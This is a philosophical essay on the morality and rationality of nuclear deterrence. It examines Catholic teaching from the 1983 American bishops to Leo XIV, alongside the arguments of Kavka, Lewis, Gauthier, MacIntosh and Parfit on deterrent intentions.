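This answer removes the absurdity, but the inconsistency remains. If the intention is never permissible, it is not permissible for an interim period, even if it is a comparatively small wrong. McMahan's charge therefore holds without his theory about degrees of wrongness, provided that the deterrent the bishops accepted did include the forbidden intention.

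### Could the bishops answer?

The bishops might deny that it did. They had been assured that American policy did not target civilians as such, and they could say that they accepted only a deterrent that met this condition. They claimed to speak "as moral teachers, not as technical experts", so they could reasonably state what a government may not intend without judging whether a particular government intended it. On this reading their letter is consistent, because it accepts only deterrents that involve no wrongful intention.

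Such a deterrent may never have existed. The bishops thought that even strikes on military targets might be disproportionate, and the wrongful intentions principle applies to a disproportionate attack as well as to murder. The official assurance is also hard to reconcile with Weinberger's statement to the Senate about being able to strike the Soviet Union's "urban industrial society". A government could perhaps confine its plans to small strikes on remote bases, which McMahan agreed might be legitimate. But he argued that in nearly every realistic case the enemy fears a limited strike because it might escalate. The bishops' position is therefore consistent only if it relies on a kind of deterrence that might be too weak to work.

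Barrie Paskins, the philosopher whose argument about planning an assault Kenny had quoted, thought Western deterrence was immoral because it rested on a conditional intention to wage all-out nuclear war. Yet he recommended deep unilateral cuts rather than immediate, complete disarmament. McMahan reports Paskins's analogy of a man whose mistress depends so completely on their affair that she might kill herself if he left. The affair is wrong, but ending it abruptly would also be wrong. Paskins observed that there are "no God-given rules of disengagement", so people need prudence as well as principle when withdrawing from a position they should never have taken up.

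McMahan answered that the analogy persuades us because many of us do not think adultery is absolutely forbidden. If the analogy involved a policy of genocide instead of an affair, nobody would accept a gradual withdrawal.

Paskins's analogy also conflates two things that a person can end at different speeds. The man could stop sleeping with the woman today and still visit her, help her with money and find her a doctor for as long as she needed it. A government could likewise decide today never to destroy a city and then take years to dismantle its weapons safely. An absolutist can accept this gradual disarmament, but not a gradual abandonment of the intention. But Paskins needed the government to give up the intention gradually, because weapons that everyone knew would never be fired might no longer protect the country while it disarmed. If the government kept its decision secret, it would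 be bluffing, and its crews would still have to be willing to fire. Paskins's case for delay thus depends on the danger of stopping suddenly, as McMahan said.

Many Catholics continued to take the stricter view. A 2023 article in the Catholic Herald argued that even a leader who is secretly bluffing has a wrongful intention, because he intends his subordinates to be willing to commit murder.

### Francis and the condemnation of possession

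The conditions the Church had set on its acceptance of deterrence in the early 1980s allowed it to withdraw that acceptance without changing its principles. If deterrence was permissible only as a step towards disarmament, it would stop being permissible once governments no longer treated it as one. Vatican diplomats began to argue this after the Cold War. In an address reproduced in Scoop's *Vatican Aide's U.N. Address on Disarmament*, one of them told the United Nations that the old policies of deterrence "must lead now to concrete disarmament measures".

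Francis went further in November 2017, when he told a disarmament conference at the Vatican that, if one also considers the risk of an accidental detonation, both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession" deserve firm condemnation. At Hiroshima in November 2019, he said that using atomic energy for war and possessing nuclear weapons are both immoral.

His 2017 statement names three possible objects of condemnation: the risk, the threat and the weapons. The reference to accidents differs most clearly from the argument about intention. A warhead can explode by mistake even if the people holding it would never choose to fire it, so the criticism still applies to a state that is bluffing or has no settled plan for its weapons. But the strength of the argument depends on the estimated danger of an accident. If engineers made accidental detonation almost impossible, the argument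 would lose most of its force, though the other dangers of a nuclear arsenal would remain.

The 2019 statement includes no such estimate and seems to condemn possession itself. Taken literally, it is too broad. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) quotes the South African foreign minister's claim that his country is the only one to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. South Africa still possessed the weapons while it was dismantling them, and nobody would blame it for that. Francis presumably meant keeping the weapons available for war or deterrence. But then ownership alone does not make possession wrong, and the question is again whether the fault lies in the owners' readiness to use the weapons or in the danger they impose on everyone else.

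Francis's condemnation also goes beyond what most defenders of the wrongful intentions principle had claimed. A state that kept a few weapons only for use against the military targets Grisez thought legitimate would satisfy his principle but still fall under Francis's condemnation. Justifying the wider condemnation requires a further premise, either that nobody can keep nuclear weapons without some wrongful readiness to use them, or that keeping them is too dangerous whatever the owners intend.

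Catholics who disagree with the wider verdict could start from this gap. If Quinlan, himself a Catholic, was right that a strike on a military target need not be murder, the argument from intention gives no reason to condemn all possession, and their disagreement with Francis is largely about how dangerous the weapons are and whether disarmament would be safer. They can draw only limited support from John Paul II, who accepted deterrence only "in current conditions". *La vocazione di pace dei cristiani*, an Italian Catholic editorial published by Interris under Leo XIV, argues that governments have plainly abandoned the shared prospect of gradual, internationally controlled disarmament, and urges Christians to oppose the theory and practice of nuclear deterrence. On that account, applying John Paul II's standard today already leads to a condemnation of deterrence.

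The Vatican has also supported a legal ban on nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in July 2017 and in force since January 2021, forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use them. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. In Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a Vatican diplomat says that its significance "cannot be overstated".

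### Leo XIV

Leo XIV has continued to call for disarmament. Newsmax's *Pope Leo Urges Russia, US to Renew Last Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2026) reports that on 4 February he appealed to Russia and the United States not to let New START lapse the next day. The treaty limited the number of strategic weapons each side could deploy but left both deterrents in place. Asking states to keep it is compatible with condemning the deterrents it permits, because a limit on weapons can be better than no limit even if it is wrong to have any.

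In July, the Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book* quoted the pope's foreword to a collection of his writings on peace, in which he states that it is "not atomic weapons that generate peace, but disarmament". This contradicts the usual justification for deterrence, that it works, but does not settle whether a deterrent that did keep the peace would be permissible. The wrongful intentions principle matters most in that case.

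Critics have apparently accused Pope Leo XIV of being soft on nuclear weapons, since Archbishop John Wester of Santa Fe, New Mexico, defends him against that charge in *Once again, Pope Leo XIV has been attacked for proclaiming the Gospel*. Wester replies that papal documents of the past several decades show the popes to be "adamantly against nuclear weapons". The popes did all want the weapons gone, but Wester doesn't mention that John Paul II was willing to accept them for the time being.

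Leo may also change how Catholics argue about war. According to USCCB's *Encyclical*, a news report on his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, he questioned whether the just-war framework remains valid in modern warfare. The bishops of 1983 had used that framework to both affirm and limit a right of defence. Leo still affirms the right. *Full text of Pope Leo's Nov. 26 general audience* shows that on 25 November 2026 he repeated the Council's condemnation of the arms race and its statement that governments "cannot be denied the right to legitimate defense", but did not mention nuclear deterrence.

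## Kavka's three moral paradoxes of deterrence

The American bishops forbade any intention to kill the innocent but accepted deterrence for a time. Five years earlier, Kavka had argued that this ban may not apply to deterrent intentions. In his view, it can be right to form an intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. The same reasoning led him to conclude that a rational and morally good person cannot form this intention and ought to try to become morally worse, though he found these two conclusions harder to accept.

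### Special deterrent situations

Kavka begins with a superpower he calls N. N believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation can reliably protect it from a nuclear attack, or from nuclear blackmail that would let its rival dominate the world. It is confident that the threat will work if it is sincere, but it fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. It also recognises that it ought not to retaliate if a surprise attack destroyed it anyway. Kavka calls this predicament a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

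1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. This intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence, or less.
4. If the offence occurred, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

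The first condition holds only where a bluff would probably fail. This might be because the defender is a poor liar, is a group that must decide collectively, or faces a shrewd opponent who knows it well. Kavka thought that bluffing is usually promising and that few real situations would qualify. But writers on strategy often claimed that nuclear deterrence works only if the government really means to retaliate, and if they were right, the balance of terror might be one of those situations. Kavka also thought the paradoxes would matter even if no real case existed, because they would show that some widely accepted moral principles hold only if certain possible situations never arise.

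### What Kavka assumes about catastrophes

To determine what one ought to do in such a situation, Kavka assumes that consequences decide what is right when the difference between the best act and its alternatives is enormous, for example when a very large number of lives depend on it. He does not assume that they always do. He measures consequences by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

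He then restricts the assumption in three ways. It applies only when the agent is trying to prevent great harm rather than produce great benefits. It applies only if people will probably suffer serious injustice unless the agent performs the most useful act. And that act must carry at most a small risk that the agent will do something "inherently evil", such as deliberately killing innocent people.

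The first two restrictions prevent anyone from using the assumption to justify, say, ruining one man to make a million others rich. Kavka added the third to make the assumption compatible with absolutism. An absolutist believes that one must never deliberately kill the innocent, but it doesn't follow that one must never do anything that might lead one to kill them. Kavka illustrated the kind of risk he meant with a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang and so risks becoming someone who kills on purpose. He contrasted the youth with a driver who speeds to a hospital with a sick passenger and risks killing someone by accident. A government that forms a deterrent intention takes the same kind of risk as the youth.

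This restriction satisfies fewer absolutists than it seems to. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez forbid the choice to kill as well as the killing, however small the chance of an attack. Kavka admitted in a footnote that an absolutism extended in this way would block his argument. In the revised version of the paper reprinted in his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he now claims to accommodate only "some absolutists".

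### An example in numbers

Kavka gives no figures, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose that an enemy attack would kill 100 million people and that retaliation would kill another 100 million. If the defender has no intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 20 per cent and the defender will not retaliate. If it has the intention, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but it will retaliate if the attack comes. The expected deaths are:

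- without the intention: 0.20 × 100 million = 20 million
- with the intention: 0.01 × (100 million + 100 million) = 2 million

The intention to retaliate reduces expected deaths by 18 million. But once the enemy has attacked, retaliating would save nobody and would raise the death toll from 100 million to 200 million.

The result doesn't depend on these exact figures. Since retaliation would double the number of deaths, the intention reduces expected deaths whenever it more than halves the chance of an attack, in this case to below 10 per cent.

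The total doesn't show that the intention endangers people in the enemy's country, who were not at risk before. Without the intention, all 20 million expected deaths are on the defender's side, whereas with it there are 1 million on each side.

### The right intention to do wrong

Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do something one knows would be wrong. By definition, an agent in a special deterrent situation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, so retaliation would be wrong. But the intention to retaliate is probably necessary and very likely sufficient to prevent a terrible injustice. Forming it is by far the most useful act, and it carries only a small risk that the agent will have to retaliate. Kavka's assumption applies to cases like this, so he concludes that it is right to form the intention.

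The wrongful intentions principle implies the opposite. Kavka thought the principle fails here because it makes the morality of an intention depend entirely on the act intended. It therefore leaves out the intention's autonomous effects, which come from merely having it. In the example, only the 1 million expected deaths from possible retaliation matter under the principle, and not the 19 million expected lives that the intention saves by making an attack less likely.

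Kavka's argument challenges people who already allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. It gives a strict absolutist no new reason to allow an exception, since he would not accept the other 19 million as a justification.

In his book, Kavka accused his critics of testing the argument with examples that lack its essential features. The philosopher James Sterba had described a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman hopes not to shoot, and his threat will probably work, but he is plainly wrong to form the intention. Kavka answered that this gunman is not preventing any injustice, and that if you had stolen the money from him and he needed it for an operation to save his child's life, it would no longer be clear that he was wrong.

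Kavka's revised example also lacks an innocent victim, an essential feature, because the person in danger is now a thief. Nuclear retaliation would mostly kill innocent people. To match it, the gunman would have to threaten the thief's small daughter, and then far fewer people would excuse him. Kavka uses an innocent victim when he reworks an example by the philosopher Douglas Lackey, but there the intended wrong is only spitting in someone's face, and it prevents a massacre. Neither example shows that one may form an intention to kill the innocent.

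#### Risks to people who gain nothing

Dworkin had objected that a government must be able to show the people it puts at risk that they benefit from the policy overall. The government in the example above could not show this to the enemy's civilians, whom it puts at risk. Kavka considered the requirement too strict, since it would rule out quarantining people with an infectious disease unless they gained from it themselves. He thought that large enough benefits to some people can justify a practice that harms others.

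But unlike a quarantined patient, the enemy's children are not themselves a source of danger. Kavka's comparison with cars is closer, because cars endanger people who never drive. But those deaths are accidents, and Dworkin had also argued that we would not accept a practice that caused as many deaths on purpose. Kavka replied that we accept the family, although parents deliberately injure thousands of children every year and we might reduce violence by raising children in state institutions. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because people who support family life do not intend the beatings, whereas a government that practises this form of deterrence intends to kill if the occasion arises. The reply works only for someone who thinks the size of the risk matters much more than the intention behind it.

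### Why a good person cannot form the intention

If it is right to form the intention, a good person will want to form it. Kavka's second paradox is that a person who is both rational and morally good cannot do so. The argument has three steps:

1. A morally good person treats conclusive moral reasons against an act as conclusive reasons for him not to do it.
2. A rational person does not intend to do something that he thinks he has conclusive reasons not to do, even on a condition.
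3. A person in a special deterrent situation knows that he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If he is rational and good, he therefore cannot intend to retaliate.

Kavka doubts that someone in this position could form the intention to retaliate by gritting his teeth and promising himself to do it. Perhaps a few exceptional people could give themselves a disposition to retaliate just by making such a promise. Their intention would still not be rational, because a rational intention has to come from one's reasons for doing the act, and these people would have reasons only for having the disposition. Kavka grants that people sometimes do things for no reason, such as humming a tune, without being irrational. But it would be irrational to hum if one knew that the noise would give away one's hiding place.

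Kavka explains the difficulty by describing an intention as both the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the act intended. Usually, either both acts are worth doing or neither is. An exception can arise when a small country deters an invasion by being ready to resist even if resistance would be suicidal. The readiness serves the country's aims, although acting on it would defeat them.

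A vengeful person who wants to punish the attackers regardless of the harm to others has no such difficulty and can simply decide to retaliate. Kavka later pointed out that this person may not even be irrational, since retaliation serves his ends if he cares about revenge and is indifferent to the enemy's civilians. His intention then raises a moral paradox but not one about rationality.

The result conflicts with what Kavka calls the right-good principle, according to which an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Most people would allow exceptions for a good person who is ignorant or not quite perfect. But the agent in this case knows all the relevant facts, and Kavka describes him as being in a prison of his own virtue because his goodness, together with his rationality, prevents him from doing what is right.

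It is odd to say that an act is right for someone who cannot do it, since people do not usually have a duty to do the impossible. In the 1987 version, Kavka says instead that it would be right for such agents to form the intention "if they could". This is more defensible but also less paradoxical. A defender of the right-good principle can say that no right act is available to the good person, who therefore has not failed to do anything he ought to do. The paradox regains its force only if the good person has some other way to acquire the intention.

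### The duty to become worse

The good person can't decide to retaliate as he is now, but he may be able to become someone who can. He would have to give grossly mistaken weight to some of his reasons, for example by coming to prefer revenge to innocent lives. Kavka's third paradox is that it can be morally right for a rational and good person to corrupt himself deliberately, or at least to try.

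Strategists had already discussed handing retaliation to vengeful people or to machines, and Kavka adds the option of handing it to one's own future self. An agent who has nobody else to rely on may have to turn himself into someone willing to retaliate. He cannot do this by an act of will, so he has to start a process he expects to change him, such as a programme of re-education. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the habits of his hard-working classmates. The agent could also try to make himself irrational, but Kavka thinks this is less likely to work and might itself be a kind of corruption.

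This conflicts with the virtue preservation principle, which holds that it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce one's moral virtue. Kavka thought that most people regard self-corruption as among the vilest projects, and the duty to preserve one's virtue as a special duty that includes all the others. They might make an exception for a doctor who suppresses his sympathy for patients in unavoidable pain to treat them better, since only his feelings change. They might also excuse a social worker who joins a gang to reform it and expects to pick up some of its values as a side effect. Neither exception covers an agent who changes what he is willing to *do* as a means of preventing an attack.

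The paradox can arise without nuclear weapons. The philosopher Donald Regan suggested a case to Kavka in which a villain credibly threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself. Kavka's assumption about catastrophes then directly implies that the man should do so, without any claim about deterrent intentions. Kavka preferred the longer argument because it shows how the three paradoxes are connected.

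Kavka considered the objection that a good man should bluff rather than try to corrupt himself, because the attempt would probably fail. He answered that self-corruption might sometimes be more promising than bluffing, and that the man could in any case do both, by bluffing while he tried to acquire the real intention and continuing to bluff if he never acquired it. When the threatened disaster is bad enough, even a small additional chance of preventing it matters a great deal.

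Kavka also states a variant of the paradox in which it can be wrong for an agent who is already partly corrupt to reform. Suppose that a commander has come to hate the enemy and is ready to destroy its cities. He wants to overcome his hatred, but if he did, the enemy would find out, and the chance of an attack would rise from 1 to 20 per cent. By Kavka's reasoning he should stay as he is, since reforming would add 18 million expected deaths. Kavka suggests that real nuclear powers might be in this position, which makes the variant more important in practice than the case of a saint who trains himself to hate.

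#### The risks of a corrupted character

Someone who has learned not to care about killing millions of people may do evil beyond the retaliation he was preparing for, such as starting a war himself or torturing prisoners. In a footnote, Kavka accepts that forming the intention can create a risk of other evil acts, and he restricts his claim to situations in which the combined risk is small. The restriction matters because the 1 per cent in the example covers only the danger of having to retaliate. If the change also created a 10 per cent chance that the agent would launch an unprovoked war and kill 200 million people, it would add 20 million expected deaths and leave everyone worse off.

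Governments also rarely corrupt themselves in the way Kavka imagined, and instead ask other people to do so. In *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, a Polish article on Kavka's first paradox, Pustoszkin reports that the philosopher Daniel Farrell blames those who support and carry out a deterrent policy for leading people in the defence establishment into moral ruin. Pustoszkin agrees that superiors who deliberately instil an intention to retaliate in their subordinates would wrong them, though less seriously than if the superiors intended to retaliate themselves. Kavka's good man gives up his own virtue to protect others, so the case for admiring him is much stronger than the case for admiring a government that sacrifices a young officer's virtue by training the officer to be ready to destroy a city.

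#### Three people and Nagel's objection

Kavka brings out our mixed feelings about self-corruption by comparing three men who face that choice. A man who refuses and lets the disaster happen shows a love of virtue, but he may care too much about his own purity and too little about others. A man who corrupts himself makes a great sacrifice, but his success makes us wonder how good he was to begin with. A man who sincerely tries and fails is willing to make the sacrifice, and his virtue is too deep to remove. Kavka thought it typical of the paradox that we admire this third man most, though he is the only one who fails to do what he set out to do.

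The philosopher Thomas Nagel seems to have denied that such a sacrifice is possible. In *War and Massacre*, an essay on the moral basis of restrictions on warfare, Nagel (1972) called it "an incoherent notion" that one could be justified in sacrificing one's moral integrity for a good enough end. If one were justified in doing it, one would be preserving one's integrity.

Kavka agreed that this would be true if people could lose their virtue only by doing something wrong, because an act cannot be both justified and wrong. But a person can also lose virtue by starting a process that later makes him worse. For example, a detective might be right to join a criminal gang but grow crueller there, so that after five years he no longer minds hurting people.

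This answers Nagel if integrity means having a good character. If it means never acting against one's moral principles, the detective had integrity when he joined, and Nagel is right about that moment. But Nagel would still have to explain what happened to the detective's integrity afterwards. Kavka needs only the claim that a justified act can leave a person morally worse, and Nagel's argument does not refute that claim.

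### Judging acts and judging people

Kavka uses the term "bridge principles" for the wrongful intentions principle, the right-good principle and the virtue preservation principle, which all connect judgements about acts with judgements about the people who perform them. They support an attractive but, Kavka argues, false picture of morality, in which a good person sees what there is most reason to do, intends to do it for those reasons, and does it, so that his goodness, his intention and his act always agree. Kavka thinks the picture fails because people judge acts partly by their consequences but judge a person largely by his values and by what he is willing to do, and these two standards conflict in a special deterrent situation.

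Two kinds of theorist can avoid the problem. An act-utilitarian, who thinks the right act is always the most useful one, can accept all three paradoxes and give up the bridge principles. What Kavka calls an extreme Kantian, who thinks only character and will matter morally, can reject the paradoxes and let the disaster happen. Kavka thought both views were too one-sided to express what most people believe. A less extreme theory may not escape the problem. If virtue includes benevolence, for instance, a truly virtuous person may feel obliged to prevent a catastrophe even if doing so makes him less virtuous.

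In 1978, Kavka saw no fully satisfactory solution, but by 1987 he had become more confident about the first paradox. He set out three claims that cannot all be true: that retaliation would be wrong, that it is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, and that it is wrong to form an intention to do wrong. He complained that the American bishops seemed to accept all three. His own solution was to exempt what he called problematic intentions from the wrongful intentions principle. These are intentions that do harm if anyone carries them out but do more good by being held. He thought whoever first accepted the principle had probably never considered such strange cases.

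A small change of wording makes this solution easier to accept. In the original paper, Kavka states the principle as the claim that it is wrong *to intend* to do wrong. In the book, he states it as the claim that it is wrong *to form the intention*. He could then concede that the deterrent intention and the person who has it are morally defective, while denying that it was wrong to form the intention. This keeps much of what made the original principle attractive. It will not satisfy Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, for whom forming the intention is itself the wrongful choice. Kavka has to regard that choice as more like taking a harmful drug for a good purpose, where one may regret what the drug does without regretting having taken it.

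Kavka also changed his definition of the special deterrent situation. The original third condition compared only how much harm the attack and the retaliation would do. The revised condition takes probabilities into account and requires that a rational utilitarian assessment substantially favour having the intention. In the earlier example, if the intention lowered the chance of an attack only from 1.5 to 1 per cent, it would raise expected deaths from 1.5 million to 2 million, and the revised condition would clearly exclude the case.

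Since nobody knows the real probability of a nuclear attack, Kavka also extended his assumption about catastrophes to cases in which one cannot calculate reliable expected utilities but the possible outcomes differ enormously. This makes his argument easier to apply to real governments but also weaker. Almost anyone can see from the figures in the example why the intention is useful, but a government without such figures has to decide that utilitarian reasons favour the intention without knowing how much it reduces the danger.

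### Attempts to remove the paradox

In response to Kavka, Seager (1984), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, granted that deterrence might well involve a paradox but questioned whether nuclear deterrence is an example. He defined a moral paradox as a situation in which about equally plausible principles support radically different judgments of the same action. Kavka's first paradox fits this definition because his assumption about catastrophes conflicts with the wrongful intentions principle over whether it is right to form the intention to retaliate. But if the most useful policy did not involve that intention, or if the planned retaliation spared the innocent, the two principles would no longer conflict.

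Seager mentioned a possible case of this kind, in which a weapon with a very limited range, perhaps a neutron bomb, might let a state threaten only the enemy's leaders, generals and military machinery. The state would then no longer be in a special deterrent situation, because the threatened punishment would not fall on innocent people. Seager called this option relatively pleasant but implausible. He also considered the probabilities of the various outcomes crucial. In the example, if a state could reduce the chance of an attack to 1 per cent without any intention to retaliate, it would expect 1 million deaths instead of 2 million, and under Kavka's own assumption it should give up the intention.

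This objection restricts the paradox to fewer cases but does not solve it. Kavka had never claimed that nuclear deterrence definitely met his conditions, and in 1987 he still concluded that nobody knew whether it did. A defender of deterrence who relies on his argument therefore has to show that the government needs a wrongful intention. Lee, by contrast, treated nuclear deterrence as a real case of a paradox, but his paradox was about rationality.

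Pustoszkin tries to solve the paradox while keeping all of Kavka's premises, including the wrongful intentions principle. She distinguishes intending to deter from intending to retaliate. Deterrence is good and retaliation is bad, and the same is true of the two intentions if each takes on the moral quality of its object. A leader can intend to deter without intending to retaliate by building the weapons, training the crews and leaving the final decision open. Only an actual attack would then show whether he is a moral person.

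The distinction is sound, but it does not apply to the case Kavka described. In a special deterrent situation, the agent probably has to intend to retaliate, and not merely be undecided. A leader who can deter the enemy while undecided is not in that situation. If he can't, his good intention to deter gives him a reason to form the bad intention to retaliate, so the paradox remains. Pustoszkin herself says that a leader who came to intend retaliation would be neither moral nor rational, which is close to Kavka's second paradox.

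### Lewis on the benefactor and the fiend

Lewis dealt with the first paradox by judging the intention and the retaliation separately. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, he then worries that this answer is too quick, because the same person may both form the intention and retaliate, and we may want to know what to think of that person.

If the United States really did need a wrongful intention to deter the Soviet Union, then the officers who formed that intention did what they had to do to protect their country, and everyone in it owes them thanks. But they are also now ready to massacre millions when they have no country left to defend. Lewis calls them both great patriots and "fiends in human shape".

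He did not object to vengefulness as such. He doubted that anyone could love his country without being at all disposed to harm its enemies, and he refused to reproach an Afghan patriot who wanted to avenge his countrymen. But nuclear vengeance would mostly hit the wrong people. In his view, the inhabitants of Moscow, like those of Warsaw and Prague, obeyed the Soviet government largely out of fear and were among its victims. Love of country could not excuse an officer who was ready to kill them for revenge.

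Lewis wrote of the officer, "He is a man who does right and would do wrong." He saw no need to combine the two judgements into one. Only someone who had to send the whole man to heaven or hell would need a single verdict, and as an atheist Lewis left that problem to people who believe in a last judgement. He compared the officer to a conscientious Nazi, an example he took from the philosopher Philippa Foot. The Nazi wrongly believes that he has a duty to kill Jews, and he resists every temptation to neglect it. Lewis recognised the man's steadfastness and detested his beliefs, but declined to rate him overall.

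Self-corruption makes separate judgements even easier, because the man is good first and evil later. But Lewis thought the case artificial. He expected that if anything like it ever happened, people would stop trying to improve themselves, and good and evil would be mixed in them all along. They would then resemble Kavka's partly corrupt agent who ought not to reform, and one would have to judge different aspects of the same man at the same time.

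Lewis is right that we can manage without an overall verdict more often than we might expect. Even a criminal court tries a man for what he did, not for his whole character. But people often decide what to do by asking what a good person would do, and they can't use the officer as a guide if he is both a benefactor and a fiend. Lewis's position therefore requires giving up the right-good principle, at least in such cases. He seems not to mind this, while Kavka regarded it as a serious loss.

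Lewis compared the officer's sacrifice to a bargain in which the Devil offers to see that seven other people are saved if you give him your soul. For Christians, salvation is worth more than anything else, so accepting would be the most generous act imaginable. But you would then really be damned. You would come to hate God rather than suffer in hell with a pure heart, and for Christians, a hater of God is the worst thing a person can be. It seems you would be both a supreme hero and a damned soul.

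One could say that it is always wrong to trade with the Devil, or that a person who became like the damned for such a reason would not really be damned, or that the person would be a hero first and a damned soul afterwards. Lewis thought a Christian should give none of these answers, because in Christian belief the Devil has no power to grant or deny salvation and so could not offer the bargain. He said much the same about nuclear deterrence, because he did not believe a commander could ever know that retaliation would achieve nothing but revenge.

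## Gauthier's argument that a rational threat makes retaliation rational

Kavka and Lewis both thought that a government could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. David Gauthier rejected this view. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails, even if retaliation is pointless and suicidal. He was writing about rationality, not morality. Ten years later he concluded that his argument did not work for nuclear threats.

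### When the intention is worth having

On the standard theory of rational choice, a rational agent does whatever has the highest expected utility. Suppose that the defender's best outcome is no attack, with a value of 1. Its worst outcome is an attack followed by retaliation, with a value of 0. An attack without retaliation has some value x in between. Let p be the chance of an attack if the defender has no intention to retaliate, and q the chance if it has one. If a defender with the intention would certainly carry it out, the expected utilities are:

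- without the intention: (1 − p) × 1 + p × x = 1 − p(1 − x)
- with the intention: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q

The intention is therefore better when q is less than p(1 − x). Here x measures how much the defender still has to lose after an attack. If x is close to 0, retaliation makes the outcome only slightly worse, so even a small reduction in the chance of an attack is enough. If x is 0.9, the intention has to reduce that chance by more than nine tenths.

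In the earlier example, retaliation would double the deaths from an attack, and the intention lowered the chance of an attack from 20 to 1 per cent. A defender who wants as few deaths as possible would set x at 0.5, since an attack without retaliation is halfway between the best outcome and the worst. The inequality then gives the same threshold as before, 0.2 × 0.5 or 10 per cent. Expected utility is 0.99 with the intention and 0.90 without it, which favours forming the intention. But once the enemy has attacked, retaliating yields 0 and holding back yields 0.5, so the same values count against carrying it out.

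### From the policy to the act

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the core of Gauthier's reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Forming the intention to retaliate has the highest expected utility, so it is rational to form it.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
3. Retaliation must therefore be rational.

Kavka also accepted the second step, but he started from the irrationality of retaliation and drew the opposite conclusion. Gauthier needed a reason to trust the first step over Kavka's starting point, and his reason was a different account of what a rational agent maximises.

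On the standard theory, a rational act has to be the best one available at the time. Gauthier thought a rational agent should instead choose the best disposition, or settled way of acting, and then act on it. An agent who judges every act separately can't make a credible nuclear threat, because everyone knows he would hold back after an attack. An agent who adopts a retaliatory disposition and sticks to it can make the threat, and in the example his expected value is 0.99 instead of 0.90. Gauthier concluded that this agent is rational both when he adopts the disposition and when he acts on it. If deterrence fails, his reason for retaliating is that the expected value of his policy depended on his willingness to retaliate.

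Gauthier's defense of deterrence was part of a larger effort to show that it is rational to keep one's agreements even when breaking them would be more advantageous, because people known to keep agreements get the chance to make beneficial ones. Threats were a hard test for this idea, since carrying out a failed threat brings no such benefit.

MacIntosh observed that the argument looks like wishful thinking, because it concludes that retaliation is rational from the fact that it would be useful if it were. Gauthier could answer that usefulness is what makes things rational, even though it doesn't make claims true. But as MacIntosh pointed out, this shows at most that the intention to retaliate is rational, since an intention can be useful even if the act it may cause is not.

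The philosopher Mark Vorobej granted for the sake of argument that acts inherit their rationality from dispositions, but objected that the best disposition to have before an attack is not the best one to have afterwards. In the example, the retaliatory disposition scores 0.99 to its rival's 0.90 before an attack, but 0 to its rival's 0.5 once the missiles have landed. A defender who follows the best disposition should therefore switch to not retaliating. If he can foresee this, and if nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, he can't rationally intend to retaliate.

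Gauthier could reply that the defender had already accounted for possible failure when he chose his disposition, so recalculating after an attack would count the same loss twice. MacIntosh rejected this because, after the attack, the disposition can no longer prevent a war and can only add to the dead. Gauthier might also insist that the defender made his disposition irrevocable, but then it is doubtful whether the defender chooses to retaliate at all.

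### Lewis on judging two acts separately

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis agreed with most of Gauthier's paper but refused to infer that retaliating is rational from the fact that intending to retaliate is. He also refused to make the reverse inference, as Vorobej did. He judged each act by its own results, which in the example means that the defender should form the intention but not retaliate.

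Lewis was replying to a version of the paper that Gauthier had given at a conference. In it, Gauthier argued that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires, because calling an action irrational means claiming that nobody should perform it. Lewis accepted this definition but saw no inconsistency, since forming the intention and retaliating are different actions and the defender should perform only the first. He thought it unfortunate, but not contradictory, that the first may cause the second.

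In a footnote to his essay, Lewis offers Gauthier a better argument. Lewis holds that an intention is partly a desire, so a defender who forms the intention to retaliate has to give himself a desire to retaliate. Retaliation will satisfy that desire, so it seems that it must be rational in the ordinary sense of serving his ends.

Lewis replied that retaliation would then be rational only in a minimal sense. A defender who cares only about saving lives might use hypnosis to give himself a desire for revenge. If the enemy attacks, retaliation will satisfy this one desire but frustrate all his others, so it will not serve his desires as a whole. This answer is convincing if his other desires stay the same, but it leaves open what would follow if they changed too.

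### Parfit on useful dispositions

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, supported Lewis by questioning the claim that a deterrent policy requires retaliation. The policy requires only the intention to retaliate. If it succeeds, nobody retaliates, and if it fails, retaliating cannot make it succeed. Retaliation is thus an unwelcome side effect of a policy that may be worth having. Similarly, someone can think she ought to take a medicine that makes her drowsy without thinking there is anything good about the drowsiness.

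Parfit argued more generally that a disposition can be worth having even though it is irrational to act on it. In one of his examples, taken from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer affect him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was too.

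Gauthier was willing to call the man's crazy acts rational, pointing out that they help to convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit therefore changed the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts does no good, but on Gauthier's theory it is still rational because it results from a useful disposition.

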